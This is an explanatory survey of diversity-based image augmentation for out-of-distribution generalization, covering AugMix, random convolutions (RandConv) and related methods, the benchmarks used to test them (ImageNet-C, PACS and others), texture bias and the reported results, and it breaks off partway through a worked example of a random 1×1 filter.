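# AugMix, random convolutions and other diversity-based image augmentations for out-of-distribution generalization: what they achieve and where they fail

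## Training on one kind of image and testing on another

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as dog, elephant or guitar. It learns from labelled examples, and researchers normally test it on other images from the same source. Out-of-distribution generalization is its performance on test images from a different source with the same classes. Data augmentation can improve this performance with little extra effort. It involves altering the training images, for instance by rotating or recolouring them, and training on the altered copies too. Diversity-based augmentation makes the alterations random and very varied, and usually adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between versions of the same picture.

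Later work builds on two methods. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019) blend the results of short random chains of simple image operations. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) pass each picture through a filter with new random weights. Much of the field has since turned to large models with web-scale pre-training. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) document this shift for the related task of labelling every pixel, but they still call augmentation essential.

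### One elephant, three pictures

Suppose a model is trained on photographs that include elephants, then tested on three new images: a sharp photograph, a blurred photograph and a pencil sketch. The correct label for all three is "elephant". Blur removes fine detail but keeps the scene, the colours and the rough outline. The sketch has no colour, no skin texture and probably no background, and the artist may have exaggerated the trunk.

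The blurred photograph shows a corruption, a low-level degradation such as noise, blur or fog that leaves the depicted scene unchanged. The sketch shows what the augmentation literature calls a large semantic shift, a large change in how a class is depicted. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead reserve "semantic shift" for new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. They use "covariate shift" when the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) makes the same distinction. Under these definitions, the blurred elephant and the sketched one are both covariate shifts.

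A domain is a set of images that share a manner of depiction or an origin, such as photographs or sketches. Domain generalization means training on some domains and testing on others that were absent from training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, define the task with several training domains, the multi-source setting. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, allow only one, which makes the task single-source. That is harder. Photographs and cartoons of elephants side by side carry some information about what stays constant between depictions; photographs alone do not, so augmentation has to supply the variation. Xu and colleagues give a practical reason for accepting the handicap: data from several sources, for example several medical centres, can be expensive to collect.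 (Domain adaptation is an easier problem, because there the training procedure has access to images from the test domain, often without labels.)

The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which is ordinary training. It looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss on the $n$ training images:

$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $L$ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With enough images, this average approaches the expected loss on the distribution the images came from, but not necessarily the expected loss on other distributions. ERM also rewards any cue that works on the training images, whether or not it has to do with the object. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles and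 tortoises. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background alone predicts the label fairly well.

### Asking for equal predictions

Augmentation makes sense only if the label is still correct for the altered image. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, formally define a transformation $A$ as label-invariant if $P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid A(x))$, meaning that it leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Tilting a picture of an elephant by ten degrees meets this condition, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down does not. Colour changes can also violate it. Hendrycks and colleagues show a recolouring that may change which class of bird an image shows.

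Most methods of this family minimise some version of one objective:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big)$$

The first term is the classification loss. The second is the consistency loss, where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are versions of the same image, $f$ returns a list of class probabilities for each, and $D$ measures how much those lists differ. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the consistency loss, and setting it to zero removes the term. If $\lambda$ is very large, the consistency loss dominates, and the network may learn to return the same probabilities for every image, because doing so reduces that loss to zero.

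$D$ is usually built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one list of probabilities serves as a stand-in for another:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two lists of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is zero when the lists are identical and grows as $q$ gives too little probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. Suppose a network assigns 0.8 to elephant, 0.1 to horse and 0.1 to dog on a sharp photograph, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on a blurred copy. The order of the lists matters. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the first list from the second is about 0.39, and that of the second from the first is about 0.53. AugMix and random convolutions both avoid choosing an order by taking three versions of an image, averaging the three predictions, and adding up the divergence of each prediction from that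 average. Xu and colleagues chose this form because forcing two altered versions to match directly may be too strict.

The second term is useful because training data are finite and noisy. A perfect classifier would give equal predictions on the original and altered images, but adding the altered images to the training set with their labels does not guarantee this. Consider a linear model in which one input coordinate, $x$, is unrelated to the label, and an augmentation that doubles $x$. An ordinary least-squares fit gives $x$ a small false coefficient, because chance noise in the labels correlates with $x$. Fitting the originals and the doubled copies together shrinks this coefficient to three fifths of its size. Requiring equal predictions on $x$ and $2x$ forces it to zero.

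Yang and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression. With $N$ examples, $d$ input dimensions, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and an augmentation that disturbs $d_{aug}$ of the dimensions, training under an exact consistency constraint leaves an expected excess error of

$$\frac{(d - d_{aug})\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

Training on the added images leaves $(d - d_{aug} + d')\,\sigma^2/N$, where $d'$ is between 0 and $d_{aug}$. One of the paper's examples has 30 dimensions, 50 samples and unit noise, and the augmentation disturbs 25 of the dimensions. The result is 0.1 for the consistency constraint and between 0.1 and 0.6 for the added images.

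The theorem measures error on the training images and their altered copies. It therefore shows that a consistency loss makes better use of a given set of alterations, but not whether those alterations are relevant to sketches. It also assumes that the alterations don't change the labels. When they change the labels somewhat, the constraint has to be loosened to a finite $\lambda$, and the best value depends on the problem. For neural networks the evidence is experimental, and it also favors a consistency loss. Yang and colleagues found consistency training better on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and in AugMix the consistency loss cut the error on corrupted small photographs from 13.1% to 11.2%.

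### The test sets

A handful of test sets recur throughout this literature.

| Test set | Classes | Size | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 10,000 images, 75 corrupted versions of each | clean CIFAR-10 photographs | corrupted photographs |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 50,000 images, 75 corrupted versions of each | clean ImageNet photographs | corrupted photographs |
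| MNIST to other digits | 10 | 10,000 training images | MNIST | MNIST-M, SVHN, SYNTH, USPS |
| PACS | 7 | 9,991 images | one or three of photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | the remaining domains |
| Office-Home | 65 | about 15,500 images | one or three of art, clipart, product, real-world | the remaining domains |
| DomainNet | 345 | about 0.6 million images | some of clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | the remaining domains |
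| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 50,000 images | ImageNet photographs | black-and-white sketches |

The two corruption sets come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
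- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the purpose is to measure how a model performs on corruptions it hasn't seen.

CIFAR-10-C results are plain average error rates. ImageNet-C results are not. For each corruption $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early and rather weak network from 2012:

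$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a network's error rate divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps a hard corruption such as fog from counting for more than an easy one such as brightness. ResNet-50, the network in many of these experiments, had an mCE of 76.7 after ordinary training, which means it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that its error rate was 76.7%. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%.

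The digits test is small and quick to run. Following Volpi and colleagues, researchers train on MNIST (plain handwritten digits) and test on four other collections: USPS (digits from American mail), MNIST-M (MNIST digits over colourful backgrounds), SYNTH (computer-rendered digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary network's accuracy was 98.4% on MNIST, 79.3% on USPS, 58.9% on MNIST-M, 42.4% on SYNTH and 33.4% on SVHN.

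PACS is the standard test for changes in how objects are depicted. Li and colleagues made it because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, differing in camera or composition, and simple baselines already did well on them. Its classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The usual multi-source protocol, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes, trains on three of the four domains and tests on the one held out. Under this protocol, Wang and colleagues list an AlexNet baseline at 87.7% accuracy when photo is held out and 54% when sketch is. They point out that sketch is the only domain without colour, so a network can rely on colour in training that is missing at test time.

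*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects. Its product domain shows them without a background, and its art domain mixes sketches with paintings, so it can't be used to test on sketches alone. DomainNet can, and it is much larger. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected most of its images through image search engines and had 20 annotators remove the mistakes. Its quickdraw domain contains drawings by players of an online game.

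Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch by searching for "sketch of" each ImageNet class and cleaning the results by hand. Where a class had fewer than 50 usable sketches, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. AlexNet correctly classifies 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet images and 12% of the sketches.

### Texture bias

One explanation for such drops is that networks rely too little on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image through many small local filters. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One showed a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labelled an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape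 or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. Relying more on local texture than on overall shape is known as texture bias. Later work, including that of Xu and colleagues, counts colour as part of texture.

The bias depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained the same type of network on the result. The share of its decisions based on shape rose to 81%. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under every distortion they tried except blur, although it had not trained on any of them. This suggested that augmentations that scramble texture and leave shape alone could help with distortions nobody had planned for.

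The diagnosis is now disputed. A test with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it relies on each one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape features, and that modern training methods and architectures considerably reduce this reliance. Their findings do not change the poor results on sketches, but if Burgert and colleagues are right, an augmentation that scrambles only colours and surface patterns would not address part of the problem.

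### Distortions that do not carry over

Training on blurred images improves performance on blurred test images, but only for the same kind of blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite 2016 work by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalise to other types, and fine-tuning on several types could slightly reduce performance.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran the fullest early test, reported in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 classes, where guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a wide margin. The training sometimes improved accuracy slightly on other distortions and sometimes reduced it. The starkest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels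 black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

To test whether training on more than one distortion would help, Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each. One network's training left out only uniform noise, and the other's left out only salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks did well on everything they had trained on, but they reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

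Hendrycks and colleagues interpret these results as memorisation, meaning that the network learns to handle the particular distortions in its training set and little else. The evidence for this is limited, since the broad mixtures left out only two kinds of noise, and uniform noise was among the hardest distortions of all. Still, the results count against any plan to list the likely distortions and train on each, because the list of possible distortions has no end. Apart from some greyscale and contrast changes built into the distortions themselves, each training image received only one distortion at a time, so the experiment did not test training on random combinations.

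## The case for mixing simple image operations: AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to keep classifiers from memorising the specific distortions they are trained on. It alters the training images in so many mild ways that the network has little chance of learning each alteration individually. The alterations aren't meant to imitate the distortions a classifier might encounter in use. AugMix also adds a consistency loss to keep the network's predictions stable across the altered images.

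AugMix was also meant to avoid the drawbacks of earlier methods. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network fail, takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training and makes the network less accurate on normal images. AutoAugment, a method from 2018, searches for the sequences of operations that give the best accuracy, which takes a lot of computation. AugMix picks standard image-editing operations at random and needs neither a search nor a second network.

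### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix makes each altered version of a photograph in four steps:

1. Draw three operations at random from a fixed list. Apply only the first, the first two in sequence, or all three in sequence, with equal probability. The result is one chain. The strength of each operation is random too, so a rotation might be 2 degrees or −15 degrees.
2. Repeat this until there are three chains, each starting from the original photograph.
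3. Draw three random weights that add up to one, and use them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original photograph.

If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the chains and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ their weights, the new image is

$$x_{augmix} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one, and $m$ comes from a Beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. When the parameter $\alpha$ of both distributions is at its default value of 1, all sets of weights are equally likely, and so are all values of $m$. On average, the original makes up half of the final image and each chain a sixth.

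Suppose the photograph shows an elephant. The first chain tilts it, the second shears it and reduces the number of tones, and the third inverts its bright areas, shifts it sideways and evens out its brightness. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m = 0.4$, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain, so it looks like a multiple exposure of one elephant. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the original and 180, 120 and 40 after the three chains ends up at about 160.

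AugMix limits each chain to at most three operations because applying many in a row, though it creates variety, soon ruins the image. Most of the operations discard information. Shifting and rotating push parts of the picture out of the frame, and reducing the number of tones merges shades that used to differ. Later operations can't restore these details, so the losses accumulate, and after enough steps the label may no longer fit the image.

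Mixing limits the damage further, as a rearrangement of the formula makes clear:

$$x_{augmix} - x = (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\big(c_i(x) - x\big)$$

The total change is a weighted average of the changes made by the three chains, scaled down by $1-m$. If one chain smears the elephant beyond recognition, the other two and the original usually still show it. The images stay varied because even the same three chains give a different picture with each new draw of the weights. The result isn't guaranteed to stay close to the original, though. With $\alpha = 1$, the original has a weight of less than 0.1 in one version out of ten, and then only the short chains and the averaging limit the distortion.

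### Which operations

Hendrycks and colleagues took the operations from AutoAugment's list. They removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square patch), because these might overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and they added no noise or blur. Nine operations remained:

- five that move pixels: rotation, horizontal and vertical shearing, and horizontal and vertical shifts
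- four that change tones: posterising (using fewer levels per colour channel), solarising (inverting all pixels above a certain brightness), equalising (spreading the tones evenly over the available range) and autocontrast (stretching the tones until the darkest is black and the brightest white)

None of these operations has the same name as an ImageNet-C corruption, so the test corruptions are nominally new to the network, though some of the operations could still have similar effects.

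### The three-way consistency loss

For every training image, AugMix makes two altered versions, and the network produces three lists of class probabilities: $p_{orig}$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the altered versions. The loss is

$$L(p_{orig}, y) + \lambda\, JS(p_{orig}; p_1; p_2)$$

The label $y$ appears only in the first term, together with the original image. The altered versions influence training only through the second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $M = (p_{orig} + p_1 + p_2)/3$ as the average prediction, it is

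$$JS(p_{orig}; p_1; p_2) = \frac{1}{3}\Big(KL(p_{orig} \,\|\, M) + KL(p_1 \,\|\, M) + KL(p_2 \,\|\, M)\Big)$$

A classifier with two classes, elephant and horse, might return (0.9, 0.1) for the original image, (0.8, 0.2) for the first altered version and (0.4, 0.6) for the second. The average is (0.7, 0.3). The three divergences from this average are about 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and their mean, the penalty, is about 0.111 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Most of the penalty comes from the second altered version, which the model classifies as a horse. If the model returned (0.85, 0.15) for that version instead, the penalty would fall to about 0.007.

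If you pick one of the three lists at random and draw a class according to its probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the class gives about which list it came from. If the lists are identical, the class gives no information and the divergence is zero. A plain Kullback-Leibler divergence between two predictions can grow without limit, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, so a single badly damaged image can't dominate the loss.

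Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with only one altered version worked less well, and that adding a third altered version gave almost no further improvement. The loss requires more computation, since three images have to pass through the network instead of one. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) left the loss out when they compared AugMix with their own method, because it needs at least three times as much memory per batch.

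### Results in 2019

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the error by more than half for all four network types that Hendrycks and colleagues tried. The best of the other methods was Mixup, which averages pairs of different training images and their labels.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 30.8% | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 24.6% | 12.7% |
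| Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 22.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 22.6% | 10.9% |

The error fell for every corruption at every severity. On clean images, the mean error of the four networks fell from 5.4% to 5.1%. With the same settings, their mean error on CIFAR-100-C, the version with 100 classes, fell from 55.6% to 38.3%.

The gain was smaller on ImageNet-C. Compared with ordinary training, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The corruption error fell most on contrast, from 79 to 58, and least on brightness, from 65 to 58. Combining AugMix with training on repainted images, the remedy for texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues had proposed, lowered the mCE further to 64.9 but raised the error on clean images to 25.2%.

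A second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability. It consists of short image sequences in which a photograph gradually changes, for example by getting brighter or tilting. The score is based on how often the predicted class changes between neighbouring frames. Like mCE, it is calculated relative to AlexNet and averaged, in this case over ten kinds of change. AugMix lowered it from 57.2 to 37.4. The test is somewhat less independent of the training than ImageNet-C, because two of the ten changes are shifts and rotations, which AugMix applies to its training images. But AugMix uses no blur, and the score for motion blur improved even more, from 62 to 30.

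The remaining 2019 results concern calibration, which is the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the root-mean-square gap between the two:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) - c)^2\big]}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $C$ the confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the average gap over the four networks from 23.0% to 8.5%. On ImageNet-C, combining AugMix with an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged) kept the gap almost constant as the corruptions became more severe, even though the number of errors rose. A small gap does not imply high accuracy, since a classifier that guesses at random is well calibrated if it reports suitably low confidence.

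All of these test images are synthetic, and some researchers doubted that such gains would carry over to real photographs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, therefore collected 1,000 naturally blurry pictures from Flickr. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. The team also assembled ImageNet-R, 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, on which AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 58.9%. AugMix helped little when the test images came from a different country. When models trained to recognise types of shop from North American shopfronts were tested on French ones, the error was 56.7% with ordinary training and 55.4% with AugMix. The French buildings differ in architecture and shop design, and operations such as tilting and posterising don't reproduce those differences.

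AugMix doesn't defend against deliberate attacks either, as Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*. In the PixMix experiments, when CIFAR-10 images were given tiny malicious changes, the error was 91.3% for an ordinary network and 86.8% for one trained with AugMix without the consistency loss.

### What each part contributes

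AugMix combines random variety, mixing and a consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues tested different combinations of the three on a Wide ResNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

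On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained. Mixing adds 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The consistency loss adds 2.3 points without mixing and 1.9 with it, so the two gains overlap slightly. On CIFAR-100-C, the consistency loss instead helps more when the chains are mixed.

On ImageNet-C, random chains of the same operations lowered the mCE only from 80.6 to 76.1, which is 4.5 of AugMix's 12.2 points. Mixing and the consistency loss must account for most of the rest. AutoAugment's searched sequences, with the overlapping operations removed, did better than random ones here (72.7), although random ones had clearly won on the CIFAR sets. This weakens the idea that variety alone matters. Random choice was enough for small pictures in 10 or 100 classes, but how the altered images were used mattered more for large photographs in 1,000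 classes.

The exact settings seem to matter less. Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of chains, their length, $\alpha$ and the number of versions in the consistency loss, and the mCE on ImageNet-C barely changed. But too much mixing can hurt. When they applied AugMix on top of Mixup, the CIFAR-10-C error rose to 13.3%, from 11.2% with AugMix alone, possibly because blends of different images can look like another class.

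Another experiment gives some evidence about what AugMix changes inside the trained network. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). Hendrycks and colleagues added one wave at a time to the CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error. The ordinary network handled low frequencies well but misclassified over 80% of the images for many high ones. The AugMix network did just as well on low frequencies and far better on middle and high ones. This fits a common explanation of why classifiers are fragile, which is that they rely on fine patterns that happen to correlate with a class in the training set. Noise changes those patterns and blur removes them, so a network that depends on them less should do better on both.

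### Related methods

Several other methods also fix their transformations before training but draw them from a different set. RandAugment (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) uses AutoAugment's list as well, but keeps the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations that AugMix drops. It applies $N$ random operations in a row, all at the same strength $M$, without blending the results. It was designed to improve accuracy on clean images without AutoAugment's search, and it matched AutoAugment's 77.6% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Cubuk and colleagues also found that larger networks and training sets work best with stronger alterations.

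DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, randomly damages a network built to compress or sharpen images, then passes the photograph through it. The damage can include setting some of the network's weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that would be hard to describe as a sequence of editing steps.

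PixMix adds material from outside the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations (synthetic pictures that strongly activate particular parts of a network) and blended them into the photographs by addition or multiplication. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached an mCE of 65.8, compared with 71.0 for AugMix without its consistency loss. PixMix also has a different rationale from AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training images should gain complex structure, and that random variation alone doesn't provide it.

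PRIME keeps AugMix's procedure and replaces the operations. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, use three families of random transformations: filters, smooth warps and remappings of the colours. Within each family they choose the most random distribution that still satisfies limits on strength and smoothness, and they set the limits by eye, as high as possible while the object remains recognisable. They compared the methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50:

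| Method | mCE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment with PRIME | 51.3 |

PRIME got its scores without a consistency loss and mixes images the way AugMix does, so most of the 7.8-point gap between the two methods probably comes from the transformations. Modas and colleagues also tested PRIME's three families of transformations separately, on a 100-class part of ImageNet with a smaller network. Accuracy on corrupted images was 49.7% with ordinary training, 53.8% with warps, 59.9% with colour changes, 64.1% with filters and 68.8% with all three. AugMix reached 60.7% in the same setting, even with its consistency loss. Random filters alone did better than AugMix, which contains no filters. But a random filter can blur or sharpen an image, so some of this gain may come from the filters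 resembling the test corruptions.

In the table, adding AugMix to DeepAugment gains almost seven points, which suggests that the two methods cover different kinds of image variation. DeepAugment requires two large networks and has to produce its images before training begins. AugMix and PRIME produce theirs during training, which Modas and colleagues found takes 1.20 and 1.27 times as long as ordinary training, respectively. These figures probably exclude the consistency loss, which requires three passes through the network.

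### Corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

AugMix is still a standard baseline, but its advantage varies widely between papers. All the scores below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The most recent are from *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

| Comparison | Ordinary training | AugMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *AugMix* | 80.6 | 68.4 | 12.2 |
| Modas and colleagues | 76.7 | 65.3 | 11.4 |
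| Hendrycks and colleagues, *PixMix* | 78.2 | 71.0 | 7.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 76.7 | 72.8 | 3.9 |

The two smaller gains come from reduced versions of the method. The PixMix experiments left out the consistency loss and started from an already trained network. Yang and colleagues used the built-in AugMix module of the programming library PyTorch and trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of the original 180. The module alters images but doesn't include the consistency loss, so they probably trained without it. Anyone who switches on AugMix in an ordinary training script can therefore expect about a third of the gain in the original paper.

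Under these conditions, simpler methods do at least as well as AugMix. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 70.3 for TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation of random strength to each image, and 71.7 for Mixup. A modern 600-epoch training recipe that combines TrivialAugment, Mixup and several other techniques, but not AugMix, brought the same ResNet-50 to 66.5. ConvNeXt-base, a larger network with a 2022 design, also trained with a modern recipe, reached 53.6. Yang and colleagues' own method lowered this to 50.7. Early in training, it keeps the first-layer filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of those it kept. Combined with AugMix, it lowered mCE from 72.8 to 68.1, but also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points.

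Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, train mostly on clean images, but add noise to every image in about one epoch out of five. They got their best results by combining this schedule with other augmentations. However, they use Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise, and both are among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so part of the improvement on that benchmark is on corruptions the network has trained on. AugMix's operations were chosen to avoid this overlap. The gains they report on ImageNet-R don't have this problem.

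Networks pre-trained on very large image collections now achieve the highest scores. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning such a network can give much better robustness than training from scratch. In *DINOv3* (2025), a network pre-trained without labels, with only a linear classifier added on top, was more robust on ImageNet-C than all the other large pre-trained networks in the comparison.

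Whether a good ImageNet-C score shows out-of-distribution generalization depends on the network's training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as in ImageNet-C. A network trained on such a collection has therefore already been exposed to the corruptions in the test. They are still mostly new to a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, so the AugMix results remain meaningful, but scores from the two kinds of network measure different things.

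Li and colleagues then designed six distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Across 58 networks, scores on the new distortions were generally much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied far more. But the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the same test in a laboratory, so familiarity with the corruptions can't fully explain their robustness.

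## The case for randomising texture: random convolutions

Hendrycks and colleagues chose AugMix's operations for variety, without a theory of how domains differ. Xu and colleagues do have a theory, which is that domains differ mainly in local texture and colour, while an object's class depends more on its shape. If so, a network trained on images with constantly changing textures and stable shapes should learn to rely on shape, which carries over to new domains.

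Geirhos and colleagues had already randomised texture by repainting ImageNet images in the styles of paintings. That takes a collection of paintings, a trained style-transfer network and a lot of computation before training starts. RandConv, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead uses a single filter with random weights, and each new set of weights gives the image a new texture.

Random filters had already worked in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed the screen of the video game CoinRun through a filter with new random weights at every training step. In levels with unfamiliar scenery, their program collected the coin 58.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a program trained with random patches of the screen blanked out.

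In a small experiment with photographs in the same paper, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 40.3%, worse than guessing. Random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation raised this to only 43.5%, while random filters raised it to 84.4%.

### What a random filter does to a picture

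A convolution computes each pixel of a new image by multiplying the values in a small patch of the old image by a set of weights and adding up the products. It uses the same grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, at every position in the image. A 3×3 kernel whose weights are all 1/9 blurs the picture, because each new pixel is the average of its neighbourhood. One with 5 in the centre, −1 above, below, left and right, and 0 in the corners sharpens it.

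RandConv computes each output channel from all three input channels (red, green and blue), whereas standard image filters process each channel separately. A RandConv kernel that is $k$ pixels wide therefore has $3k^2$ weights for each output channel and $9k^2$ in total, which ranges from 9 for the smallest kernel to 441 for the largest.

The method alters an image in four steps:

1. Draw the kernel width $k$ from 1, 3, 5 and 7, with equal probability.
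2. Draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$.
3. Apply the kernel to the image.
4. Use the result as the new image, or blend it with the original.

Step 4 has two variants. The replacement variant uses the filtered image as it is, but keeps the original half of the time. The blending variant follows AugMix and draws a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each image:

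$$x_{new} = \alpha\, x + (1-\alpha)\,(x * \Theta)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the kernel and $*$ is convolution. Xu and colleagues added blending to limit the loss of accuracy on images similar to the training set, because the filtered images can look very different from the originals.

The variance in step 2 keeps the contrast of the image roughly constant. Training programs usually rescale pixel values to mean 0 and variance 1. Each new value is a sum of $3k^2$ products, and since each weight has variance $1/(3k^2)$, the sum has a variance of about 1 for every kernel size. If the weights had the same variance for every kernel size, a 7×7 kernel would produce much more extreme values than a 1×1 kernel.

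The 1×1 kernel is the simplest case, because each new pixel depends only on the old pixel in the same place. Suppose a grey pixel on an elephant has the rescaled values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the random weights are these:

| | Old red | Old green | Old blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New red | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| New green | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| New blue | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

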